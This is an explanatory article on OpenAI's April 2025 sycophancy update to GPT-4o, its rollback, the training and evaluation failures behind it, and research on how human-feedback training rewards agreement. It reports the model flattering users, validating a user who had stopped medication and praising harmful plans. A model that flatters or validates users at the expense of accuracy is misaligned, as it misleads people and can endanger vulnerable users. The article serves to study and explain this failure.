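# OpenAI's 2025 sycophancy rollback and the user revolt over retiring GPT-4o

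## What happened to GPT-4o, and what do the terms mean?

GPT-4o is an artificial intelligence model that the American company OpenAI released in May 2024. For almost fifteen months it was the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which means it answered users who had not chosen another model. Twice in 2025, users objected so strongly to a change that OpenAI reversed it within days. In April they mocked an update that made GPT-4o flatter them, and OpenAI withdrew it. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less flattering model, then restored GPT-4o for paying users after protests. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

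### ChatGPT and its default model

ChatGPT is a website and app where people type messages and get written answers. The model is the software that writes those answers, and OpenAI can replace it without changing how the app looks. The "o" in GPT-4o stands for "omni", according to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), because a single model handles text, sound and images. OpenAI offered it to free users and to subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, who could send up to five times as many messages. Developers could also build it into their own products through the API, a paid interface separate from ChatGPT.

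GPT-4o was the default model for 451 days and was in ChatGPT for 641 days altogether, according to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Apart from the original ChatGPT model, no model had been the default for longer. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the flattering update. By August the figure was 700 million, according to the software blogger Willison (2025) in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*.

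*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that GPT-4o went through five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year in ChatGPT, all under the same name. Users could therefore find it answering differently from one day to the next. The GPT-4o people asked for in August 2025 was also a different version from the one people had mocked in April.

### The events in order

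- **25 April 2025:** OpenAI finishes releasing an update that makes GPT-4o noticeably more flattering.
- **28 April 2025:** OpenAI begins the rollback, which returns users to an earlier version of GPT-4o.
- **7 August 2025:** OpenAI launches GPT-5 and begins replacing GPT-4o with it in ChatGPT.
- **8 August 2025:** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promises to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers.
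- **29 January 2026:** OpenAI announces that it will retire GPT-4o.
- **13 February 2026:** OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

Some accounts, such as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), date the rollback a day later, to 29 April. This is probably because the full rollback took OpenAI about 24 hours.

In August, OpenAI switched users to GPT-5 without a transition period. Once an account received GPT-5, the older models disappeared from it, and conversations begun with GPT-4o reopened in GPT-5. Willison recorded Altman's promise the next day and his 12 August post saying that GPT-4o was available again to all paid users. OpenAI (2026) gave users about two weeks' notice of the final retirement.

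That retirement applied to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, and business, enterprise and education customers kept it until 3 April 2026 in their Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks. Wu notes that OpenAI removed the API entry that had followed the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o on 17 February 2026, but left older, fixed versions in place.

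### Sycophancy, warmth and validation

In ordinary English, a sycophant is someone who insincerely praises the rich or powerful to get something from them. This is roughly the shared definition in the five dictionaries that Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues consulted when building a questionnaire for rating chatbots (*The Social Sycophancy Scale*, 2026). The word fits a chatbot imperfectly, since it is hard to say what a chatbot stands to gain. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) uses a looser definition, "excessively flattering or agreeable".

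"Excessively" is imprecise, and researchers have interpreted it in different ways. Some test whether a model agrees with false statements. Others test whether it takes the user's side in a personal quarrel, supports the user's existing political views, or fails to question how the user framed a problem. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists all of these as current measures of sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026), Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed experts and called sycophancy a "fragmented construct".

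Here **sycophancy** means a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. The second half of that definition does most of the work. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, draw the line in nearly the same place, and they turn it into a test with three conditions, all of which a reply must meet:

1. The user gives a cue, by expressing or implying a belief, a preference or a view of themselves.
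2. The reply moves towards that cue, for instance by endorsing the belief or by building on it without examination. A friendly tone alone does not count.
3. The movement makes the reply worse as a piece of judgment. It drops a correction the user needed, say, or sounds surer than the evidence allows.

A model passes this test if it agrees with a user who is right or comforts a user who is sad. People applying the test often, but not always, agree on which replies are sycophantic. When three annotators applied it to 48 examples, Li and colleagues measured their agreement at 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was lower, at 0.46, on whether the user had given a cue at all.

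Flattery also differs from agreement. A model can praise a user's intelligence while rejecting their argument, or accept a false premise without offering any praise. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) treats open praise as the explicit form of a broader tendency to affirm users, and cites Vennemeyer and colleagues, who found that agreement and praise are separable in a model's internal workings. A developer could therefore stop a model from praising users excessively without making it any less likely to go along with what they say.

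**Warmth** is a friendly, caring tone, with or without agreement. Psychologists treat it as one of the basic dimensions on which people judge each other, and it concerns whether someone means well. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a model's warmth as the degree to which its output leads users to infer good intentions, through signs of trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability.

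**Validation** means telling users that their feelings, beliefs or plans are justified. It matters which of these a reply validates. A patient may have good reason to fear an operation, and acknowledging this misleads nobody, but validating the patient's decision to skip the operation could mislead them about whether that is safe.

An invented example shows how the three terms differ. A man tells a chatbot that he is going to mortgage his house to start a business renting out board games by post. He says he will charge $12 a rental and that round-trip postage will cost him $18. He adds that he has never been so excited about anything, and asks whether he should go ahead.

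A cold, candid reply might be "You charge $12 and pay $18 in postage, so you lose $6 on every rental before other expenses. Do not mortgage your house for this."

A warm, candid assistant might reply, "I can tell how much these games mean to you, and it makes sense to want work you love. But the loan worries me. At these prices you would lose $6 on every rental, so more customers would mean bigger losses. Shall we see whether a pick-up service in your own town could work before you put your home at risk?"

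A warm, flattering reply might be, "What a brilliant idea! You have a vision most people lack, and that excitement is your instinct telling you it's time. Take the leap. The numbers will sort themselves out once customers discover you."

The two candid replies contain the same arithmetic and the same advice against the loan, and differ mainly in tone. The warm one validates the man's wish for work he loves, but not his plan. The flattering reply sounds just as friendly, but it also validates the plan and leaves out the $6 loss, the fact he most needs. It meets every condition of the test from Li and colleagues, because the man has shown that he hopes for a yes, the reply moves towards that hope, and the advice is worse for it. Sycophancy does not require warmth, since a curt "The plan is sound, proceed" would do him as much harm.

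Li and colleagues give a milder pair of example replies. A user complains that their adviser is overreacting and says their paper's introduction is already clear enough for a top conference. One reply praises several strengths of the introduction and suggests checking it against reviewers' likely objections before submission. The other agrees that the adviser is too cautious and sees little need to revise. Only the second reply is sycophantic by their definition, though neither is rude or contains an obvious factual error. Cases like this are harder to spot than the board-game business example, and probably much more common.

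Experimenters can vary a chatbot's tone and agreement independently, at least in the instructions they give it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, the researchers gave all their chatbots the same instructions on tone and conversational style, and changed only whether each one affirmed the user's views, stayed neutral or, in some of the studies, challenged them. People find these qualities harder to separate when they judge chatbots. Rehani and colleagues had a total of 877 people read and rate chatbot conversations, and the ratings of sycophancy and empathy were consistently linked. Some research also combines the qualities in its design. Ibrahim and colleagues included validating language among the features they used to train models to be warmer, so a finding about "warmth" may partly be a finding about validation.

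Before the trouble began, OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, that they should help users and not flatter them. A user who asks for criticism should get a "firm sounding board", a phrase Georgetown Law quotes, rather than a sponge that hands out praise. Of the three replies about the board games, the flattering one plainly breaks this rule. Developers use training to get a model to follow such a rule.

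### How training shapes a chatbot's manner

A model's basic training teaches it to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text. The model gains language and a great deal of knowledge this way, but no consistent way of treating users. That comes mostly from later stages, which OpenAI outlined in its account of the April update. The company first trains the model to imitate example answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the answers are scored, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. Each source of scores is called a **reward signal**. One signal may measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much weight to give each one.

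The weights given to different training signals can decide whether a model learns to be candid or to flatter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.2 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 70% of the weight and approval 30%, the candid answer scores 0.75 overall (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4) and the flattering one 0.41, so training favours candour. If the two weights are swapped, the totals become 0.55 and 0.69, and training favours flattery, even though nobody has told the model to flatter and both signals measure something a developer might reasonably care about. OpenAI has said that a change in its mix of signals probably helped to produce the April update.

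Users' reactions can thus reach a model as scores in training. In 2025 they also reached OpenAI as public protest, twice in under four months. The first protest seemed to be against too much validation and the second against too little. In April, people rejected a version of GPT-4o that told users far too readily that they were right, and which OpenAI called "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI advertised GPT-5 at its launch as "less effusively agreeable", and within a day people were complaining on Reddit that it lacked personality, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025). Some of those who wanted GPT-4o back told OpenAI that they preferred its conversational style and warmth. Neither a general liking for flattery nor a general dislike of it would easily explain both the April protest and the anger over losing GPT-4o.

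## How did the April 2025 update come to flatter its users?

OpenAI published its fullest explanation, a post-mortem, on 2 May 2025, a week after the update had reached everyone. The post-mortem attributes the flattery to the combined effect of several training changes that had each looked useful alone, and explains why OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not stop it. Willison (2025) had called OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin" but welcomed this one, likening it to a good engineering report on a service outage, except that the fault lay in a chatbot's personality. The post-mortem is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and the company described its diagnosis of the training as an early assessment. Later newspaper reporting supports much of the account but conflicts with it on one important point, how clearly staff had identified the problem before launch.

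### How OpenAI built the update

An update to ChatGPT's model usually includes many small changes to its training. OpenAI says its staff often test these changes separately, then combine them into one new model, which they evaluate for launch. This lets them improve the model in many ways at once, but they may not see how the changes interact until late in the process.

The April update included changes to the model's memory, the freshness of its data and how it learned from user feedback. OpenAI described the feedback change in the most detail. The update added a reward signal based on users' clicks on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The signal made sense because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong with an answer, but OpenAI later acknowledged that user feedback can also favour agreeable answers.

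Memory lets ChatGPT carry information from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI had seen cases in which this made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. One possible explanation is that a stored fact, such as a user's lifelong dream of running a shop, could prompt flattery that the current message alone would not. OpenAI did not suggest how the fresher data might have made the model more sycophantic.

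The company believed that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not say what that signal measured or how much weight each signal carried, so outsiders cannot reconstruct the calculation. In general, a signal can lose influence when a developer adds another signal, which reduces its share of the total score, or when it becomes worse at separating good answers from bad ones, for example because new data makes the two harder to tell apart.

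A developer could test two such changes separately and still be surprised, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model drafts two answers for the man with the board-game business, one candid and one flattering. The candid answer scores 0.3 higher on the primary signal, while the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher on user clicks. One team proposes giving clicks 40% of the total weight. Another proposes a data change that happens to shrink the primary signal's gap from 0.3 to 0.1.

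| Training setup | Primary gap in favour of candour | Weight on clicks | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0.3 | 0% | Candid answer ahead by 0.30 |
| Clicks added | 0.3 | 40% | 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.2: candid answer ahead by 0.10 |
| Data changed | 0.1 | 0% | Candid answer ahead by 0.10 |
| Both changes | 0.1 | 40% | 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.2: flattering answer ahead by 0.02 |

Each team can truthfully report that the candid answer still wins under its own change. The first team could even show a margin, because with a primary gap of 0.3, flattery wins only if clicks get more than 60% of the weight. The second team's change shrinks the gap to 0.1, which lowers that threshold to one third, so a 40% weight on clicks is enough for flattery to win.

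Even a lead of 0.02 can steadily shift a model towards flattery over a very large number of scored answers. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI training in the newsletter *Interconnects*, argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that the new signal was probably too easy to exploit. Developers normally turn ratings into scores by training a reward model, which is software that predicts human ratings and can then score new answers automatically. It usually learns from pairs of answers, one of which a person has chosen over the other. A thumb click concerns a single answer, so Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a different sort of reward model to predict whether a user would click up or down.

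Lambert also doubts that clicks represent users well, since frustrated people click thumbs-down but it is unclear who regularly clicks thumbs-up. When training combines several rewards, Lambert says, it will always increase the simplest one. That is probably too absolute, but if adding praise raises the total score more easily than working out a better answer, training will tend to add praise. Lambert is an informed outsider interpreting the post-mortem. OpenAI has confirmed only that it added the signal and believes the signal contributed.

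Training may not have been the only cause. In a public remark collected by Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behaviour. A system message is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before a user's first message. OpenAI changed these instructions late on the Sunday after launch, hoping to reduce the harm quickly while it prepared to restore the older model. Georgetown Law also collected a remark by Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, who said that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback, which fits the post-mortem. The post-mortem does not estimate how much of the flattery came from the instructions and how much from the training.

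OpenAI's two statements also seem inconsistent about how new the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks was. In the first, it listed this feedback among the ordinary ways it teaches models to apply the Model Spec, and said that in this update it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the post-mortem, it described the clicks as the basis of an "additional reward signal" that the update had introduced. Both could be true if clicks had previously entered training less directly, perhaps by helping staff choose example answers, and only became a score of their own in April.

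### Why human ratings can reward agreement

The invented example assumes that users' clicks favour flattery, and researchers had reason to expect something like this well before 2025. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra warned that training on human judgments could produce answers that appeal to the people judging them but are flawed. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues showed that models tended to agree with the views users gave when introducing themselves, for instance on politics or philosophy. In 2023 Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for the cause in the ratings themselves in their paper *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*.

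A team at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, took 15,000 pairs of answers in which people had marked the one they preferred. It had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the chance that a person would prefer an answer, other things being equal. From these features alone, the model predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time, about as well as a large reward model trained directly on the same data.

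Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which response people chose, though not always the best. The effect was modest, as no single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about 6%. People also rewarded truthfulness. A reader of these results in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that human ratings pull a model towards both honesty and agreement.

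Sharma and colleagues next examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, its chatbot that year. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote or generated several replies to a user who believed each one. The reward model scored a reply that convincingly agreed with the user higher than an unexplained correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time. The researchers had made the agreeing replies unusually persuasive by selecting the best of 4,096 attempts, so these figures don't measure how often this would happen in ordinary conversations, but they do show that a reward model can score a well-written false reply above a brief, accurate one.

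Optimizing against that reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. In one procedure, the researchers generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Two kinds of sycophancy became less common as they generated more answers: changing a factual answer to fit the user's suggestion, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, repetition of mistakes became more common, and so did feedback slanted towards the user's opinion of an argument. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings at that stage cannot have been its only source.

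*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains mathematically why reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a model either more or less sycophantic. For prompts in which the user holds a false belief, the paper divides the model's possible replies into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. A small amount of training makes endorsement more common if endorsing replies earn more reward on average, and rarer if correcting replies do.

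In their idealised version of training, the odds of one reply over another are multiplied by e^(β × gap), where the gap is the difference in reward between the two replies and β measures how hard the developer pushes the model towards higher rewards. In the board-game example, suppose that β is 50 and that the model starts out equally likely to give either answer. With only one of the two changes in place, the candid answer leads by 0.10 and becomes about 148 times as likely as the flattering one. With both changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.02 and becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the candid one. This modest change in the scores reverses the direction of training, so a higher β would now produce more flattery.

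Under strong training pressure, a few very high-scoring replies that endorse a user's false belief can increase sycophancy, even when replies that correct the belief score higher on average. But if a model almost never endorses a particular false belief to begin with, training has little to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They added either a mistaken suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's view and 64 that corrected it, then compared their scores. The endorsing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers generated several new replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others, as their theory predicts.

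Correction therefore scored higher on most prompts, and OpenAI's private reward models may behave differently from the public ones. The experiment also covered factual mistakes, whereas much of what people disliked in April was praise and validation. Even so, the experiment gives developers little reason to hope that averaged ratings will favor honesty on every topic.

Shapira and colleagues suggest penalising replies that endorse a false belief, by just enough to stop training from making such endorsements more common. In the board-game example, the penalty would be 0.02. They proved that this is the smallest departure from ordinary training that achieves this, but have not tested whether it preserves the other benefits of training. Applying the penalty would require software that reliably recognises endorsement, even when it is only implied, and training might lead a model to exploit that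 software's mistakes.

The bias toward agreeable answers may also depend on who rates them. A person might prefer an agreeable answer because it seems kinder, or because they share the mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason is important, the bias should be greatest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, saying that sycophancy probably results from having the same person do both, especially when that person is the user, and that researchers have studied the issue too little. Sharma and colleagues asked crowd workers who had not written the prompts to judge replies to misconceptions. The workers tended to prefer an explained correction to a persuasive falsehood, but less reliably when the misconception was harder.

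ChatGPT's thumb buttons let users rate answers to their own messages, which is the arrangement Schulman worried about. The *Wall Street Journal* reported another source of training data with the same arrangement, in an article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. People involved in the training told the *Journal* that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers to their queries and used their preferences to train updates to GPT-4o.

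These comparisons are separate from thumb clicks, and the *Journal* does not link them to the April update in particular. But they suggest that users' approval was shaping GPT-4o in more than one way. This could help explain why the March version, which OpenAI restored after withdrawing the update, was also sycophantic. The new click signal may have made an existing tendency much worse.

### What the checks before launch measured

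OpenAI checked new models in four main ways before release: offline evaluations, vibe checks, safety evaluations and A/B tests. These might have detected the flattery even if no one had predicted it, but only the vibe checks produced a clear warning.

The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI used the scores to estimate how useful the model would be to its users, and the results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. The company later concluded that these tests were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. A fixed set of prompts reveals only the faults that its scoring covers. For example, a reply that encourages a bad plan can score very well on a test that rewards encouragement but does not measure whether the plan makes sense.

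Safety evaluations could block a launch, but most concerned direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It had some tests for deception and hallucination (stating falsehoods as facts), but used these mainly to track progress. For models that might be at the frontier of AI capability, it also tested for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

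None of this would have flagged much in the flattering reply about board games, because the man is not malicious and has not asked for anything dangerous. But he is about to make a costly mistake, and the reply encourages him. After the release, OpenAI acknowledged that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, and that such behaviour could raise safety concerns.

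In the A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use. The update had just introduced the same kind of thumb ratings as a reward signal in training. If users favour flattery when they rate answers for training, they will probably favour it again in the test, so a good result was weak evidence that the training had gone well. OpenAI could learn from the test that users liked the model, but not whether they liked it because its advice was better.

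An average can also hide a problem that is confined to certain conversations. Lambert raises the possibility that the new version was a much better assistant for most purposes and failed only in personal reflection and debate. In that case, many testers could have had good reason to prefer it. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may welcome compliments less after a week of them, and a short trial might not last long enough to show this.

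In the vibe checks, experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec spent considerable time talking to each new version, looking for problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss. Some of them said the April update felt slightly off. But according to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy, even though avoiding it was part of the Model Spec. OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" and was researching related subjects, such as emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not made that research part of its launch decisions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees,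 reported that work on sycophancy tests had begun but was incomplete. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

Free, ready-made tests were also available. Georgetown Law points to two public collections, one from Anthropic and one that accompanied the research by Sharma and colleagues. In one test from the second collection, a user asks for comments on an argument, sometimes adding "I really like" or "I really dislike" it. The model is being sycophantic if its comments become kinder or harsher to match the user's opinion. In another test, the user responds to a correct answer by asking "Are you sure?" Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants, including OpenAI's GPT-4, and all five showed sycophancy.

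Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, argues in *is chatgpt actually fixed now* that the company definitely should have had such tests. He also asks what they would have shown, and it is not obvious that they would have stopped the April update. A test that compares a model's comments for users who like an argument with its comments for users who dislike it could find very little difference in a model that gushes over every argument. OpenAI would probably have needed to measure excessive praise as well as changes of position.

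### Why OpenAI launched HH anyway

According to OpenAI's post-mortem, the update did well in evaluations and A/B tests, but some expert testers had misgivings they could not easily measure. The company launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's engineers created many versions of the new GPT-4o, each using a slightly different method to improve science, coding and less tangible qualities such as intuition. They picked the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, then tested those on some ChatGPT users. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Four employees told the *Times* that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily, a measure that had become important to the team running ChatGPT.

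This selection was a second point at which users' approval could favour flattery. Versions trained differently will probably differ in how much they flatter people. If users tend to enjoy flattery, choosing the version they like best will tend to select a more flattering one, even if nobody at the company intends it. Shapira and colleagues found the same effect on a smaller scale when they kept the highest-scoring of several replies, whereas OpenAI was choosing among whole models.

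Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH a "vibe check". A member of the team told the *Times* that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that performance metrics outweighed the team's impressions in the final decision.

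Both accounts say that users in the A/B test liked the update, that people who examined it closely were uneasy, and that OpenAI gave more weight to the users. Both also blame the use of feedback in training. The *Times* reports that staff investigating afterwards identified one cause, that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI says that memory, fresher data and other changes may also have contributed, and it describes the weakened primary signal, which the *Times* does not. Only the *Times* reports the contest between versions and the higher rate of daily return. OpenAI says it examines usage patterns in A/B tests, but not what they showed in April.

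OpenAI lists the A/B test last, after the vibe checks, while the *Times* puts the vibe check after the A/B test. If the *Times* is right, the team raised its doubts when the company already had a winning version, which may have made them easier to dismiss. But OpenAI's list may simply group the checks by type, and the company had both sets of results before it made the final decision.

OpenAI and the *Times* disagree most seriously about whether staff had recognised the sycophancy. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it. According to the *Times*, the team responsible for the model's tone had recognised the problem clearly enough to set up a channel to discuss it. These statements could both be true if the discussion took place outside formal testing, or if the testers OpenAI had in mind were not the people in the channel. Even then, OpenAI's wording would omit that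 some staff had gone beyond sensing that the model was "slightly off" and had identified the fault that led to its withdrawal, which was that it validated users too much.

OpenAI wrote its account soon after the events and had internal records to draw on, but it had an obvious interest in making the warning seem vague. The *Times* relied on people recalling the decision months later, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Three employees described the Slack channel, so it probably existed. It is less clear how forcefully anyone raised its contents with the people who made the decision.

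OpenAI ran vibe checks to catch problems its other tests might miss, so good results on those tests are a poor reason to ignore a problem the vibe checks find. There was still a case for relying on the measurements. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of them to check before release, and notes that new models often seem odd in ways that testers struggle to pin down. A company that held back every update that made somebody uneasy might release very few. OpenAI has since promised to let such concerns block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.

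Lambert regards the update's flattery as an error in training and evaluation. People who train model behaviour at several AI companies had told Lambert that they gave no thought to increasing user retention. However, Lambert reports that a surprising number of respected people in AI believed OpenAI had made the chatbot more flattering on purpose and reversed the change only because of the reaction.

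That may well be true of the people doing the training. But according to the *Times*, whether users came back had become an important measure for the people managing ChatGPT, and HH did well on it. The two reports are compatible. Training rewarded answers that users liked, and the A/B test then favoured the version they liked most, so OpenAI could have ended up with a flattering model without anyone setting out to build one.

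It is not clear who gave the final approval. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but neither OpenAI nor the *Times* names who made the decision, and Georgetown Law listed this as an unanswered question in July 2025. OpenAI expected the change to be fairly subtle and did not prepare users for it. On the day OpenAI completed the release, Altman wrote on X that the company had improved GPT-4o's intelligence and personality.

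## Why was the update withdrawn, and what did the withdrawal leave in place?

OpenAI withdrew HH because users publicly ridiculed it and staff who monitored the release over its first weekend agreed that something was wrong. The company then restored GG, the late March version. This ended the most absurd flattery, but Altman's criticism of GPT-4o had also applied to GG. Later tests and news reports suggest that GPT-4o still agreed with people when it should not have.

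### What users complained about

The complaints began right away, mostly as screenshots on X and Reddit. One user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An X user called frye asked ChatGPT whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. ChatGPT praised frye's thoughtfulness and replied that they "might actually be closer to that than you realize", as quoted in the *Journal* article that To Vima republished.

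In the best-known example, a Reddit user presented a plan to sell "shit on a stick" as a gag gift. ChatGPT's reply, which Willison quotes at length, called the idea "genius" and praised the user for thinking through production, safety and marketing. It also suggested putting $30,000 into the business, VentureBeat (2025) reported. Apart from the product, the reply is very close to the invented flattering reply about board games.

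Other replies were dangerous. Georgetown Law describes a user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another user said that after an hour of conversation, GPT-4o insisted they were a divine messenger. Georgetown Law also mentions an allegation that ChatGPT endorsed terrorism.

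Screenshots cannot show how often HH gave replies like these, because people shared the most striking ones and many had set out to provoke them. In one case that VentureBeat cites, the user was only pretending to have paranoid delusions. The reply is still almost as worrying, because someone who really had them could have typed the same words.

Some critics were well known in the industry. Emmett Shear, who had briefly been OpenAI's interim chief executive, warned that models tuned to please people become unable to disagree when it would help, and said that other companies' chatbots had the same problem. Clement Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, reposted concerns about psychological manipulation. Adler told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had released a model whose goals clearly differed from those the company intended.

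In a Reddit Q&A just after the rollback, Jang said that some users had enjoyed the outgoing, emoji-filled version and found it inspiring for brainstorming and design, while others found it embarrassing. The A/B test had already suggested that some users liked it. Those who liked it complained less publicly, or at least their complaints attracted less attention.

### The rollback, day by day

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, staff spent the next two days monitoring early usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. That day Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap.

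On Monday the teams that work on ChatGPT met at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call an impromptu war room. Turley recalled thinking, "We need to solve it frickin' quickly." The company started the full rollback that day and spread it over about 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. It restored the older version for free users first, then for paying users.

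Changing the system prompt was the faster remedy because it requires no training and can affect the next reply. But it leaves the model itself unchanged. If training has made praise very likely, an instruction to praise less has to counteract that tendency in every reply, and it may work in only some conversations.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what the company changed on Sunday night. Willison believes that it removed the line "Try to match the user's vibe", but OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied this. An instruction like that could plausibly make flattery worse. The man with the board-game business is thrilled about his plan, so a reply that matches his mood will sound thrilled too, which makes it awkward to bring up the $6 loss on each rental. Deleting the line would remove one reason for the model to sound enthusiastic, but it would not teach the model to check the arithmetic.

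Jang said on Reddit that system prompts can influence a model's tone and how well it follows policy, but are too blunt to reliably produce subtler behaviour, such as disagreeing gracefully. OpenAI was therefore relying more on changes to training. Training can also overshoot. Jang said that early efforts to stop models from stating falsehoods had produced models that hedged excessively.

### The version that came back

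In its first statement, OpenAI told users that they now had an earlier version "with more balanced behavior". Most coverage did not describe that version further. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in the *Times* that it was GG, from late March, which was among "the last couple of" updates Altman had referred to. The *Journal* also reported that OpenAI went back to a March version and that the model remained sycophantic. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates the restored version to November 2024 instead, but the two newspapers agree on March, and the *Times* had interviewed dozens of OpenAI employees.

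GG was probably the version that OpenAI announced on 27 March and, as Wu notes, also made available to developers through the API. If so, GG had been in ChatGPT for about four weeks before HH replaced it, and it had caused no comparable public outcry.

OpenAI could have restored a version older than GG, but according to the *Times*, it did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A rollback can only restore an existing version, and OpenAI had none that combined GG's mathematics with an earlier version's behavior. Making one would have required new training. GG was a reasonable choice for a company that needed to act within a day, but it was harder to defend as a long-term default, and GPT-4o stayed the default until August.

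Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from advanced AI, argued that people were talking about sycophancy only because GPT-4o was so bad at it, and that future systems would flatter more skilfully and be harder to catch. This may also help to explain why GG had attracted so little mockery, since a chatbot quietly taking a user's side in an argument with their sister is harder to ridicule in a screenshot than one that sees promise in soggy cereal.

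### How GPT-4o behaved in later tests

Some quick checks after the rollback were encouraging. When a CNN reporter asked ChatGPT whether she was a god, it offered to explore the idea as a metaphor but added that "no evidence supports that any human is an actual deity" (CNN, 2025). But this was one answer to an easy question, and on 8 May Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, was still asking publicly whether ChatGPT had really been fixed. By then the developer Tim Duffy had released syco-bench, a sycophancy test that anyone could use to compare models.

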